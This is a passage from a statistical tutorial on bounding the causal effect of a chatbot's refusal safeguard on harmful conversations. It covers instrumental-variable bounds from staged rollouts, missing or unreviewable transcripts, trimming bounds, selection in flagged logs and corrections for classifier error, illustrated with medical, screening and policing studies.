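The log gives eight equations, one for each combination of offer, model and harm. For example, a fraction 0.0016 of the conversations with the offer were harmful and lacked the safeguard. The users who lack the safeguard despite the offer are never-takers and defiers. Their harmful conversations are of two kinds: those in which the safeguard would have prevented the harm, and those that are harmful under both models. This makes four types, whose shares must add up to 0.0016. Finding the lowest and highest values of a sum under these equations is a linear program, a standard problem that a computer solves immediately.

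The sixteen shares contain fifteen free numbers and the log fixes only six, so nine can still vary. The following population reproduces the log exactly and has the highest effect the program can find.

| Share of all conversations | Safe under both | Safeguard causes harm | Safeguard prevents harm | Harmful under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-takers | 0 | 0.0984 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Compliers | 0.5952 | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0012 |
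| Always-takers | 0.2994 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0 |
| Defiers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect is 0.0984 + 0.0006 − 0.0036 = 0.0954, the same upper bound as before. Nearly all of it comes from never-takers, who would all have a harmful conversation if they used the model with the safeguard, which they never do. Richardson and Robins attribute the width of the bounds to this cell and the corresponding cell for always-takers. No data from the rollout can restrict how never-takers fare with the safeguard or how always-takers fare without it, because neither situation occurs.

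### The closed form and its width

The program is small enough to solve symbolically. Let p10.0 be the share of conversations without the offer that were harmful and lacked the safeguard. The first digit indicates harm, the second the safeguard, and the digit after the point the offer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The other seven shares are named in the same way. The lower end of the range is the largest of eight expressions in these shares, and the upper end is the smallest of eight others. The table lists all sixteen with their values in the running example.

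| Lower end: the largest of | Value | Upper end: the smallest of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p11.1 + p00.0 − 1 | −0.3046 | 1 − p01.1 − p10.0 | 0.0954 |
| p11.0 + p00.1 − 1 | −0.9010 | 1 − p01.0 − p10.1 | 0.6990 |
| −p01.1 − p10.1 | −0.8998 | p11.1 + p00.1 | 0.1002 |
| −p01.0 − p10.0 | −0.3058 | p11.0 + p00.0 | 0.6942 |
| p11.0 − p11.1 − p10.1 − p01.0 − p10.0 | −0.3086 | p01.1 − p01.0 + p00.1 + p11.0 + p00.0 | 1.3914 |
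| p11.1 − p11.0 − p10.0 − p01.1 − p10.1 | −0.9050 | p01.0 − p01.1 + p11.1 + p00.1 + p00.0 | 0.1950 |
| p00.1 − p01.1 − p10.1 − p01.0 − p00.0 | −1.7944 | p11.1 − p10.1 + p00.1 + p11.0 + p10.0 | 0.1056 |
| p00.0 − p01.0 − p10.0 − p01.1 − p00.1 | −0.6088 | p11.0 − p10.0 + p00.0 + p11.1 + p10.1 | 0.6912 |

Palmer, Ramsahai and colleagues, in *bpbounds*, offer an R package and a web page that do this arithmetic.

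The first row explains why the width can't exceed the sum of the noncompliance rates in the two halves. Subtract its lower expression from its upper one and collect the terms that belong to the same half:

(1 − p01.1 − p11.1) + (1 − p10.0 − p00.0) = Pr[D = 0 | Z = 1] + Pr[D = 1 | Z = 0].

The right-hand side is the share of users offered the safeguard who lack it, plus the share of users not offered it who have it, here 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The other seven rows can only raise the lower end of the range or reduce the upper end, so the range is never wider than this sum. The sum equals 1 minus the difference in uptake between the two groups, 1 − (0.9 − 0.3). If the offer raised uptake by only 5 percentage points, the range could be up to 0.95 wide.

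The first four rows are the bounds of Robins and Manski, and they are enough for the running example. The last four matter in odd cases, such as one Balke and Pearl invented. A firm mails samples of an antacid to a random tenth of a city's households, and ulcers are more common among people who took the antacid, 50% against 26%. The first four rows put its effect on ulcers between −0.36 and 0.01. All eight put it between −0.23 and −0.15, so the antacid prevents ulcers on average, despite the plain comparison. The case is odd because only 31% of the people who received a sample took the antacid, against 64% of those who did not, which means that many people must be defiers. Swanson and colleagues' review shows that, under the strongest form of the assumptions, the last four rows help only if the data contain evidence of defiers.

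Balke and Pearl use an imagined lawsuit over the antacid to show that an average effect is a poor guide to a single case. The plaintiff received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer. The same data imply that at least 93% of such people would have stayed well without the antacid. A safeguard that reduces harm on average could likewise be the probable cause of a particular harmful conversation.

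### Two medical trials and the trouble with rare harms

Balke and Pearl's 1997 article applied the bounds to two real trials. In the first, researchers gave vitamin A to children in randomly chosen Indonesian villages and recorded who survived. The effect on the probability of survival lies between −0.1946 and 0.0054. Giving the supplement to every child might therefore prevent up to 5.4 deaths per 1,000 children, or cause up to 194.6. The usual instrumental-variable estimate, which divides the difference in survival by the difference in uptake, was about 0.0032, or 3.2 deaths prevented per 1,000.

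The second trial tested cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Noncompliance was 60.6%, about three times as high as in the vitamin A trial. Yet the drug's effect on the chance of a substantial fall in cholesterol lies between 0.262 and 0.868, which rules out both harm and a small benefit.

The trial with much better compliance gave the less useful answer because deaths were rare. A supplement can't save more children than would otherwise die, so it could save at most a few per 1,000. But about 200 per 1,000 children in the villages assigned vitamin A never received it, and the bounds allow for the implausible possibility that it would have killed them all.

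Refusal training is in the same position as vitamin A. In the running example, the upper end of the range equals 0.0018 plus the share of users with the offer who switch back, minus 0.0064. If the other figures stayed the same, it would fall below zero only if that share were under 0.46%, which few products with a menu of models could expect. *Nonparametric bounds in two‐sample summary‐data Mendelian randomization*, a paper on studies that use genetic variants as instruments, advises against relying on such bounds unless the instrument is very strong, ideally with a strength above 0.5. The invented offer has a strength of 0.6, but the bounds based on it alone still don't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

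Swanson, Holme and colleagues (2015), in *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials*, met the same difficulty in a Norwegian trial of screening for bowel cancer with 98,792 participants. About two thirds of those with an invitation attended, and nobody else had access. Had everyone attended, the ten-year risk of bowel cancer would have changed by something between −0.6 and +37.0 percentage points. The lower figure is useful to a health service because it limits what screening can achieve. The upper one supposes that every person who ignored the invitation would have developed cancer after being screened. (The article prints the first two upper expressions of the table above with a plus sign before the last term. The minus sign is correct, and the article's own results agree with it.)

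### What the cap adds

Outside knowledge about the unseen outcomes now goes much further than it did without the offer. Let n be the harm rate that users who switched back would have had with the safeguard, and let a be the rate that users who found the guarded model on their own would have had without it. Then

average effect = (0.0018 + 0.1 × n) − (0.0064 + 0.3 × a) = −0.0046 + 0.1 × n − 0.3 × a.

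With the 4% cap on both rates, the effect lies between −0.0166 and −0.0006, so the safeguard reduces harm. The same cap without the offer gave −0.0268 to 0.0132, which includes zero. The rollout without the cap does not establish a reduction either.

The margin is only 0.6 per 1,000, and the break-even cap is 4.6%, since −0.0046 + 0.1 × 0.046 = 0. Only n matters here, because a higher a makes the safeguard look better. In the log, users who switched back had harmful conversations at a rate of 1.6% (800 in 50,000) without the safeguard, so refusal training would have to nearly triple that rate for the average effect to be zero or worse. A critic who thinks that possible would have to show that retries with a cover story, or something like them, produce extra harm on a large scale.

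If we assume that the safeguard does not raise the average harm rate among those who switched back, n is at most 1.6% and the upper end drops to −0.0030. Swanson and colleagues made the corresponding assumption about the Norwegians who ignored their invitation to screening. For bowel cancer in participants aged 55 to 64, this lowered the upper end of the range from +34.5 to −0.2 percentage points, while the lower end stayed at −0.7. They considered the assumption plausible for bowel cancer but less so for death from any cause, which screening might affect in unintended ways.

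### The effect among users whom the offer moves

Many analysts would report a single number from this rollout, −0.006, which requires the further assumption that there are no defiers. Under that assumption, we can get the size of each group from the table of counts. Everyone who switched back is a never-taker, so never-takers make up 10% of users. Everyone who has the safeguard without the offer is an always-taker, so always-takers make up 30%. The remaining 60% are compliers.

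The compliers' harm rates follow by subtraction. In the half with the offer, 0.0018 of conversations are harmful and took place under the safeguard, and these come from compliers and always-takers. In the other half the figure is 0.0006, all from always-takers. The compliers therefore account for the difference, 0.0012, and dividing by their share of 0.6 gives a harm rate of 0.002 with the safeguard. Their harm rate without it is (0.0064 − 0.0016) / 0.6 = 0.008. The effect among compliers is 0.002 − 0.008 = −0.006, a fall of 75%. Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in uptake gives the same answer, −0.0036 / 0.6. The economists Imbens and Angrist (1994) gave this calculation its modern interpretation as an effect on compliers.

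In the article on screening, Swanson and colleagues doubt that an estimate for compliers should stand alone. When noncompliance occurs on both sides, nobody can identify individual compliers, because a user who has the guarded model after an offer may be a complier or an always-taker. Compliers can also differ greatly from the other groups. In the Norwegian trial, among unscreened participants aged 55 to 64, 16.2% of never-takers died within ten years, compared with 7.0% of compliers. In the running example, 1.6% of never-takers would have a harmful conversation without the safeguard, compared with 0.8% of compliers.

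Which effect matters depends on what the company is deciding. If it plans to give everyone the new default and keep the menu, the people whose model changes will mostly be compliers, and −0.006 is close to the number it needs. If it plans to retire the old model, it will also force the safeguard on never-takers, who include the users most determined to get forbidden text, and −0.006 does not estimate the effect on them. The average effect covers everyone, so a regulator should ask for its bounds as well.

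### Testing the assumptions

Economists long believed that no data could contradict the claim that a variable is an instrument. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper written in 1995, showed that they can. The reasoning needs only the ranges from the two halves. E[Y(1)] is at least p11.0, by the half without the offer, and at most 1 − p01.1, by the half with it. If the first number exceeded the second, no value of E[Y(1)] would fit, and at least one assumption would have to be false. The same comparison for the other pairs gives four instrumental inequalities:

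p11.0 + p01.1 ≤ 1, p01.0 + p11.1 ≤ 1, p10.0 + p00.1 ≤ 1, p00.0 + p10.1 ≤ 1.

In the running example the sums are 0.899, 0.301, 0.105 and 0.695, so the offer passes. But when harms are rare, almost any offer would pass. The first inequality would fail only if p11.0 exceeded 0.1018, which would require over a third of the guarded conversations in the half without the offer to be harmful, compared with the actual 0.2%.

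Ruling out defiers makes the test sharper, because it then compares harms with harms. Always-takers use the guarded model in both halves, and compliers use it only in the half with the offer, so p11.1 must be at least p11.0. By the same logic, p10.0 must be at least p10.1. The running example satisfies both, with 0.0018 against 0.0006 and 0.0064 against 0.0016. If the notice announcing the guarded model had frightened its users into better behaviour, the first comparison would have failed only if their harmful conversations had fallen by more than two thirds, so it would have missed a fall of one half.

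Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for the assumptions. Richardson and Robins add that the four inequalities cannot detect a direct effect of the offer on compliers, who are the majority here. When the offer has two values, these inequalities capture everything the data can reveal about the assumptions, but *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012) notes that they no longer suffice when it has three, as it could in a rollout with several waves. If the company recorded the safeguard as a continuous quantity, such as the share of a user's messages that the guarded model answered, the data could not contradict the assumptions.

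### How a rollout can break the assumptions

Since the tests are so weak, the instrument has to be justified by how the company ran the rollout. The exclusion restriction is the more fragile assumption. Drug trials protect it with a placebo, but software companies usually tell people about a new model. In the Norwegian trial, the invitation alone might have made people think about bowel cancer and change their habits. Users who read a notice that a model has "improved safety" might likewise behave more carefully, or take it as a challenge. Suppose the notice alone stopped 300 users of the guarded model from having a harmful conversation, so that 900 appear in the log instead of 1,200. The upper end under the 4% cap would rise by 300 / 500,000 = 0.0006, which is exactly enough to bring it to zero. Sending the same notice to both halves would remove much of this problem.

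The guarded model itself can also change users' behaviour by deterring requests they expect it to refuse. In the ordinary log this deterrence counted as selection, but in a rollout the user types the opening request after the offer. The company therefore has to redefine Y(1) as the outcome if this account used the guarded model, whatever its owner then asked, and deterrence becomes part of the safeguard's effect. Results from the two kinds of data therefore concern slightly different effects.

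The offer may also change what the company records. If the new default came with a redesigned screen that hid the report button and halved the number of reports, the log would show 3.5 incidents per 1,000 with the offer and 7.0 without it, even if the safeguard did nothing. This is almost exactly the gap in the example.

Some refused users may also open a second account that still has the old default. Their harmful conversations are then counted in the half without the offer instead of the half with it, so each one widens the gap between the halves by two. In the example, the gap is 3,500 − 1,700 = 1,800 harmful conversations. If 900 of the 3,500 came from second accounts of people in the half with the offer, counting them in that half would give 2,600 on each side, and the offer would show no effect.

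If refused users move to another provider, the log no longer records the harm. The estimate may still be right about the company's own conversations, but the amount of harmful text in the world falls by less than the estimate. It would take 1,800 such moves to cancel the whole gap. The company could roughly estimate how many users left by comparing how many accounts become inactive in each half, but not what those users did next.

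Economists have a way of handling a third option. *Inference for Treatment Effects Conditional on Generalized Principal Strata using Instrumental Variables* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that offered places in Head Start, an American preschool programme, to families who might otherwise use a different preschool or keep the child at home. The trial's analysts assumed that any family that changed its plans because of the offer switched to Head Start. The usual ratio then mixes the effect on children who would have stayed at home with the effect on children who would have gone to another preschool. In the rollout, the same assumption would be that users who react to the offer move to the guarded model. The users who matter most here, those who leave for a competitor because of a refusal, violate that assumption.

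Even users who stay in their assigned half can influence one another. If one of them posts a way around the guarded model on a forum, always-takers in the other half can use it too, so the two halves are no longer separate experiments. A partial rollout may also overstate the safeguard's benefit, because few people have a reason to look for ways around the guarded model while an unguarded one is a click away. After a full release they would have a reason, and the harm rate with the safeguard could rise above anything the rollout recorded. Randomly assigning whole organisations or regions limits the first problem but not the second, and it leaves far fewer independent units.

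Finally, many rollouts do not assign users at random. A company may start with its own staff, volunteers, paying customers or a small country, and any of these groups may be more or less risky than other users. In their review, Swanson and colleagues list calendar time and geography among the instruments that researchers commonly propose, and warn that neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for them. In the running example, if the two groups' harm rates under the same model could differ by as much as t, the upper end under the 4% cap would rise to −0.0006 + t. With a difference of 0.6 per 1,000, the bounds would no longer show that the effect is negative, and volunteers could easily differ from other users by more than that.

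Recorded traits can partly correct for this. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, 2025) extends the Balke-Pearl bounds to observational data with measured confounders. If a company gave early access to paying customers in some countries, the offer might be as good as random among customers with the same plan and similar past use. This again assumes no unmeasured confounding, but now in who received the offer instead of who chose the model. The assumption is easier to defend when the company used a written rule to decide who got the offer, because outsiders can read the rule but can't find out why each user chose the model.

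## Conversations that cannot be reviewed

The analysis so far assumed that reviewers could open every conversation in the log, but real companies cannot read some of theirs. This problem differs from unreported harm. If a user deletes a chat, the log has no value for Y. The company cannot recover that value, but it can count how many are missing. If a harm goes unreported, the transcript exists but the log has L = 0, as it does for a harmless conversation, so the company doesn't know which rows are wrong or how many.

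### Why conversations go missing

Chat products commonly let users opt out of data use, delete old conversations, or open temporary chats that disappear after a while. Contracts with businesses, and with developers who build on a model, often prevent the company's researchers from reading the text. For example, Aubakirova and colleagues classified text only from OpenRouter users who had accepted a discount. If the outcome comes from a survey, many users never answer it.

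The convenient assumption that outcomes are "missing at random" is often implausible, according to Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024) in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*. It requires that, among conversations with the same recorded traits, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to whether the conversation was harmful. In medical records, the equivalent assumption can fail because patients may skip a follow-up visit when they feel well or when they are too sick to come.

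Harm may be more or less common in the missing conversations than in those that can be reviewed. Someone who wants weapon instructions may open a temporary chat before asking, or delete the transcript after getting an answer. Either habit makes harm more common among the missing conversations. But a lawyer may use temporary chats to protect clients, which adds harmless conversations to the missing ones, and a company may preserve a transcript because somebody complained about it, which makes harmful conversations easier to review than others. The safeguard can also change which conversations go missing, because a user who received only a refusal has little reason to hide it.

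### Bounds for one group and for the comparison

Manski first set out the worst-case calculation in 1989 with an example about homelessness, which Molinari retells. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and return six months later to see who has found a home, but they can locate only some of them. The overall rate of finding a home is an average of the rate among those they locate and the unknown rate among those they don't.

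For conversations, let r be the share that reviewers can open, h the harm rate among these, and u the unknown harm rate among the rest. Then

harm rate = r × h + (1 − r) × u,

and since u lies between 0 and 1,

r × h ≤ harm rate ≤ r × h + (1 − r).

The range is as wide as the share of conversations that are missing. The same calculation gave 0.9% to 10.9% for the 1,000 conversations in the first section.

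Now suppose that reviewers can open 80% of the conversations in each group of the running example, and that the familiar rates of 2 and 10 per 1,000 hold among those. They find 960 harmful conversations in 480,000 with the safeguard and 3,200 in 320,000 without it. The harm rates in the full groups are then

with the safeguard: 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × u1 = 0.0016 + 0.2 × u1,

without it: 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × u0 = 0.0080 + 0.2 × u0.

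The difference is lowest if all the missing conversations with the safeguard were harmless and all those without it were harmful, and highest in the opposite case:

−0.2064 ≤ difference ≤ 0.1936.

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski published bounds of this kind for randomized experiments in 2000, and Rubinstein and colleagues extend them to observational data. The range is sharp for the same reason as Manski's worst-case range for the effect. Its width is 0.4, the sum of the two missing shares. Harm is so rare here that the range would include zero even if only slightly more than 0.8% of each group were missing.

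With the 4% cap on u1 and u0, the difference lies between −0.0144 and 0.0016, a range that barely includes zero. The range would exclude zero if the cap were below 3.2%, or if the cap stayed at 4% and the missing share fell from 20% to below 16.7%. A company might reduce the missing share by asking a sample of users who opted out for permission to read their chats, although those who agree may again be unusual.

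Some companies might avoid the problem by counting every unreadable conversation as free of incidents, which assumes that nothing harmful happens in deleted chats. The rates would then be 1.6 and 8 per 1,000, the lower ends of their ranges, and the difference would be −6.4.

These ranges are for the difference between the two groups' harm rates, not the effect of the safeguard. Even if the company recovered every missing transcript and knew that difference exactly, a determined minority of users could still account for all of it. The effect also depends on q1 and q0, the unobserved harm rates each group would have had under the other model, and missing transcripts add to that uncertainty.

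### A mixture of harmless and informative gaps

Worst-case bounds treat every missing conversation as suspicious, whereas the missing-at-random assumption treats none of them that way. Rubinstein and colleagues work in between. They suppose that the missing outcomes are a mixture. Some are missing for administrative reasons, such as a storage period that ran out, and have the same harm rate as reviewable conversations with the same recorded traits. The others are informative, meaning that their absence may be related to harm. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart, but an analyst may be able to limit the share w that is informative. For one group, and ignoring recorded traits,

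harm rate = h + (1 − r) × w × (u − h),

where u is now the harm rate among the informative cases only. Setting w = 1 gives the worst-case formula again, and w = 0 gives missing at random.

| Assumption about the missing 20% | Rate with the safeguard | Rate without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016 to 0.2016 | 0.0080 to 0.2080 | −0.2064 to 0.1936 |
| Harm-rate cap of 4% | 0.0016 to 0.0096 | 0.0080 to 0.0160 | −0.0144 to 0.0016 |
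| Cap, and missing conversations at least as harmful as reviewable ones | 0.0020 to 0.0096 | 0.0100 to 0.0160 | −0.0140 to −0.0004 |
| Cap, and at most a quarter of the gaps informative | 0.0019 to 0.0039 | 0.0095 to 0.0115 | −0.0096 to −0.0056 |
| Missing at random | 0.0020 | 0.0100 | −0.0080 |

In the invented data, the cap is enough to show a lower harm rate with the safeguard as long as no more than 83% of the gaps in each group are informative. An analyst who distrusts both the cap and w can instead assume, as with confounding, that the missing conversations' harm rate differs from the reviewable ones' by up to some factor, in either direction and separately in each group. The break-even factor is about 16, compared with only 5 for confounding. The missing transcripts are the smaller threat here because reviewers see four fifths of each group's outcomes, whereas the log contains no information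 about q1 or q0.

Rubinstein and colleagues tried the method on insurance records of 11,618 Americans over 66 with schizophrenia who had recently started an antipsychotic drug. They compared each of five drugs with all the others on diagnoses of type 2 diabetes and psychiatric hospital stays 12 months later. For every drug, more than 20% of the outcomes were missing, for unknown reasons. If the gaps were uninformative, haloperidol lowered the risk of diabetes by 11.8 percentage points. The worst-case range for that effect was −36.2 to +23.5 percentage points.

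They then assumed that informative gaps could only hide a higher risk. Haloperidol's benefit survived if at most 40% of the gaps among its users were informative. For quetiapine, with an estimated benefit of 4.2 points, the limit was 17%. Informative missingness would have to multiply the risk of diabetes by 10.7 to explain away the haloperidol result, but only by 1.7 for quetiapine. The results on hospital stays were much more fragile. The largest estimated effect was 2.1 points, and it survived only if at most 5% of the gaps were informative. All of these results also depend on there being no unmeasured confounding.

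A chat company should be able to limit w more tightly than these researchers, because its systems can often record why a conversation is unavailable. An expired storage period is less worrying than a deletion five minutes after the last reply. However, the method requires that reviewers can see at least some conversations in every recorded group. If contracts prohibit the review of any business conversations, the company has none from which to estimate that group's harm rate, even if it labels the gap "administrative". It then has to use a cap for that traffic or limit its claim to consumers.

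### Trimming bounds

Another approach assumes that the safeguard can make some conversations go missing or keep some from going missing, but not both. It makes no assumption about how harmful the missing conversations are. In 2003, Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin studied the related problem of patients who die before anyone can measure their outcome. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed the trimming procedure to study the Job Corps, a large American job-training programme. Researchers had a randomized experiment but could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training may have affected who had a job.

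The method needs random assignment, so this example uses the staged rollout and looks at the effect of the offer. Suppose reviewers can open 82% of conversations in the half with the offer and 80% in the half without it, and that the harm rates among these conversations are 3.4 and 7.0 per 1,000, as before. That makes 1,394 harmful conversations out of 410,000 with the offer and 2,800 out of 400,000 without it.

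Assume that every conversation reviewable without the offer would also be reviewable with it. The 400,000 are then all reviewable either way. Since the lottery made the two halves alike, the half with the offer also contains about 400,000 such conversations, mixed with 10,000 that are reviewable only because of the offer. Nobody knows which 10,000 these are, so the analyst removes 10,000 in the two most extreme ways:

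- If the 10,000 include all 1,394 harmful conversations, the remaining 400,000 have a harm rate of 0.
- If the 10,000 are all harmless, the remaining rate is 1,394 / 400,000, or 3.5 per 1,000.

Subtracting 7.0 puts the effect of the offer between −7.0 and −3.5 per 1,000. The Horowitz-Manski range for the same data, −203 to 177 per 1,000, is more than a hundred times as wide. Trimming separately within each group of conversations that have the same recorded traits can narrow the first range further, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains.

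The result is less informative if the offer makes conversations harder to review. If 78% are reviewable in the half with the offer, the analyst has to trim 10,000 conversations from the half without it, and these could include all 2,800 harmful ones. The range becomes −3.8 to 3.4 per 1,000. Trimming is less of a problem when the outcome is common. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had to trim 23.7% of the control group for one task, and the range for the estimated effect of −5.0 was still entirely below zero, from −7.0 to −3.3. For another task it trimmed 29.3%, and the range included zero, from −1.6 to 1.9.

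The assumption that a safeguard affects missingness in only one direction may be false, because refusals give some users less to delete but may send others to a temporary chat to try again. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which violating this assumption produces a range of 0.02 to 1.46 when the true effect is zero. In the rollout with 82% and 80% reviewable, bringing the upper end to zero would take about 1,400 harmful conversations that the offer would have made unreviewable, or 0.3% of that half. The assumption is weakest for these conversations, which matter most to the estimate, because people who retry a forbidden request are especially likely to have them.

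Even when the assumption holds, trimming bounds the effect only for conversations that would be reviewable both with and without the safety measure. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) calls the corresponding people "always-responders". This restriction is natural for wages, because someone without a job has no wage to compare. But a deleted chat still contained text, and weapon instructions are just as dangerous in a temporary chat. Trimming leaves out the conversations that users most wanted to hide, so a regulator should not accept its result as the effect on all conversations.

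### When the log holds only flagged conversations

Some logs contain only the conversations that a classifier or a user flagged. An analyst might then compare the share of flagged conversations that reviewers find harmful, with and without the safeguard. Research on policing shows why this comparison can be badly misleading.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines studies that use records of police stops to measure racial bias in the use of force. These records omit the many people whom officers see but do not stop. In a blog post about the article, Knox and colleagues imagine encounters that are identical except for the civilian's race, in which officers stop white civilians only for serious violent crimes but stop Black civilians whatever they are doing. If officers then use force equally often against the people they stop, the records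 seem to show no bias. Yet much of the force against Black civilians is used on people whom the officers would have ignored had they been white.

Adding control variables does not solve this, because selecting on stops itself makes the two groups different. The assumption that the recorded stops are comparable anyway is called "subset ignorability". *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* proves that it can hold only if the bias from selection exactly cancels the bias from omitted variables.

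In New York's records for 2003 to 2013, the usual analysis implied that racial bias led officers to handcuff about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians. After correcting for selection, Knox and colleagues estimated about 56,000. (In a later correction, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reported a coding error that slightly changed some of the article's figures for Black civilians but none of its conclusions.)

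The correction also assumes, among other things, that officers never stop a white civilian whom they would have let pass if the person had been Black or Hispanic. This is again an assumption that selection works in only one direction. Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, tested how much the result depends on it, using software that, like Balke and Pearl, lists every possible type of case and searches for the smallest and largest possible effects. Among recorded stops, the effect of being Black rather than white on the chance of force was between 10.6 and 12.1 percentage points under the original assumptions. Without the one-direction assumption, it was between −23.7 and 20.7 points. Allowing up to 5% of stops of white civilians to violate the assumption gave a range of 2.0 to 20.7 points, so the finding of bias holds with a few exceptions but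 not with an unlimited number.

The same thing can happen with flagged conversations. Imagine an experiment that randomly assigns 500,000 conversations to a model without the safeguard and 500,000 to a model with it, with no switching. A classifier reads the models' replies and flags every harmful conversation, along with some harmless ones. Without the safeguard, 5,000 conversations contain harmful text and 10,000 are flagged. With it, 1,000 contain harmful text and only 2,000 are flagged, because polite refusals don't look dangerous to the classifier. Half of the flagged conversations are harmful under either model, so the safeguard appears to do nothing if only flagged conversations are compared. It prevented 8 harmful conversations per 1,000, but most of the conversations it made harmless were not flagged and so are missing from the log.

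A different classifier could produce the opposite mistake. Suppose both models produce 5,000 harmful conversations, but each refusal triggers a flag, and the guarded model refuses many harmless chemistry questions, raising its flagged total from 10,000 to 50,000. The harmful share of flagged conversations falls from 50% to 10%, so a safeguard that prevents no harm appears to cut it by 80%. Because a safeguard may remove some flags and add others, the assumption that it changes flagging in only one direction would be hard to defend here.

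A simple partial remedy is to count all conversations, including those that were not flagged. Knox and colleagues show that, under their other assumptions, the average effect on all encounters would be identifiable if researchers knew how many minority and white civilians the police encountered, including those they did not stop. Police forces do not have these totals, but a chat company knows how many conversations each model served. In the first experiment above, dividing by 500,000 instead of by the number of flags gives the correct rates of 2 and 10 per 1,000. A company that publishes figures on flagged conversations should therefore publish the totals too.

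Dividing by the total works only if every harmful conversation gets flagged. Knox and colleagues make the equivalent assumption, which they call mandatory reporting. They defend it partly by pointing out that New York's officers must file a report when they use force, but a user who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions and gets them has no such duty.

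## How unreported harms change the answer

Suppose reviewers could open every conversation in the running example, but the company records only the harms that its classifier, reviewers and users flag. The logged rates of 2 and 10 per 1,000 then count only flagged harms. Working out the true rates shows how much of the gap between the logged rates could come from incomplete logging. It does not by itself give the safeguard's effect, because users still chose which model to use.

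### Dividing by the reporting rate

Start with a log that has no false reports, so all 5,200 entries are truly harmful conversations. The reporting rate is the share of harmful conversations that reach the log, s1 with the safeguard and s0 without it. In each group,

logged rate = reporting rate × true harm rate,

so the true rates are 0.002 / s1 and 0.010 / s0. Dividing one by the other gives

true ratio = (0.002 / 0.010) × (s0 / s1) = 0.2 × s0 / s1.

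| Reporting rate with the safeguard | Reporting rate without it | True harms per 1,000 with it | True harms per 1,000 without it | Difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 10 | −8 | −80% |
| 50% | 50% | 4 | 20 | −16 | −80% |
| 25% | 50% | 8 | 20 | −12 | −60% |
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 20 | 10 | +10 | +100% |
| 100% | 10% | 2 | 100 | −98 | −98% |

If the same share of harms goes unreported in both groups, the 80% fall is correct but the difference of 8 per 1,000 is too small. For example, if the company misses half of all harms in both groups, the true difference is 16 per 1,000. The percentage and the difference can also be wrong in opposite directions. If 25% of harms are reported with the safety measure and 50% without it, the logged fall is too large (80% instead of 60%) and the logged difference is too small (8 per 1,000 instead of 12).

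The apparent fall in the harm rate disappears if a harm is one fifth as likely to be logged with the safeguard as without it. The break-even factor for hidden differences between users was also 5, because both factors equal the ratio of the two logged rates.

If we know nothing about reporting, the true rates could be anything from 0.2% to 100% with the safeguard and from 1% to 100% without it. The difference then lies between −0.998 and 0.990, so the log says almost nothing. If each reporting rate is somewhere between 10% and 100%, the extremes are

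0.002 / 1 − 0.010 / 0.1 = −0.098 and 0.002 / 0.1 − 0.010 / 1 = 0.010.

Applying the 4% harm-rate cap to the true rates would raise the lower end to −0.038 but leave the upper end at 0.010. Assuming that the two reporting rates are similar helps much more. If they differ by at most a factor of 2, and each is still at least 10%, the difference lies between −0.090 and −0.006, so it is negative. A company that wants to defend its 80% figure should therefore argue that it misses harms about equally often under both models. Showing that it misses few harms would also work but is probably harder.

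### False reports

Logs also contain harmless conversations, like the crime novel that a classifier mistakes for a confession. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that correctly stay out of the log. If h is the true harm rate and s the reporting rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, then log entries come from two sources:

logged rate = s × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h).

Collecting the terms in h and solving, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does in two lines, gives

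h = (logged rate − (1 − specificity)) / (s + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when one AI model grades another's answers.

Suppose that both models in the running example have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999. The true rates are then

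with the safeguard: (0.002 − 0.001) / 0.799 = 0.00125,

without it: (0.010 − 0.001) / 0.799 = 0.01126.

False reports add roughly 1 entry per 1,000 conversations to each group, which is half of the entries logged with the safeguard but only a tenth of those logged without it. Removing them lowers the ratio from 0.20 to about 0.11, so the true reduction is 89% rather than 80%.

The two kinds of error also bias a single group's logged rate in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues show that the logged rate is too high when the true rate is below a threshold and too low when it is above. With these error rates, the threshold is 0.001 / 0.201, or about 0.5%. The log therefore overstates harm with the safeguard (0.2% logged, 0.125% true) and understates it without the safeguard (1.0% logged, 1.13% true).

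The log limits how common false reports can be. If harmful conversations are at least as likely to be flagged as harmless ones, the share of harmless conversations that are flagged cannot exceed the share of all conversations that are logged. Only 0.2% of conversations with the safeguard are in the log, so specificity there must be at least 0.998. At exactly 0.998, all 1,200 entries would be false and the safeguard's group would contain no harm. Between 0.998 and 1, small changes in specificity greatly change the true ratio. If specificity is the same for both models, the ratio is 0.16 at 0.9995, 0.11 at 0.999 and 0.06 at 0.9985. An audit of harmless conversations would have to be precise enough to distinguish one false flag per 1,000 from two.

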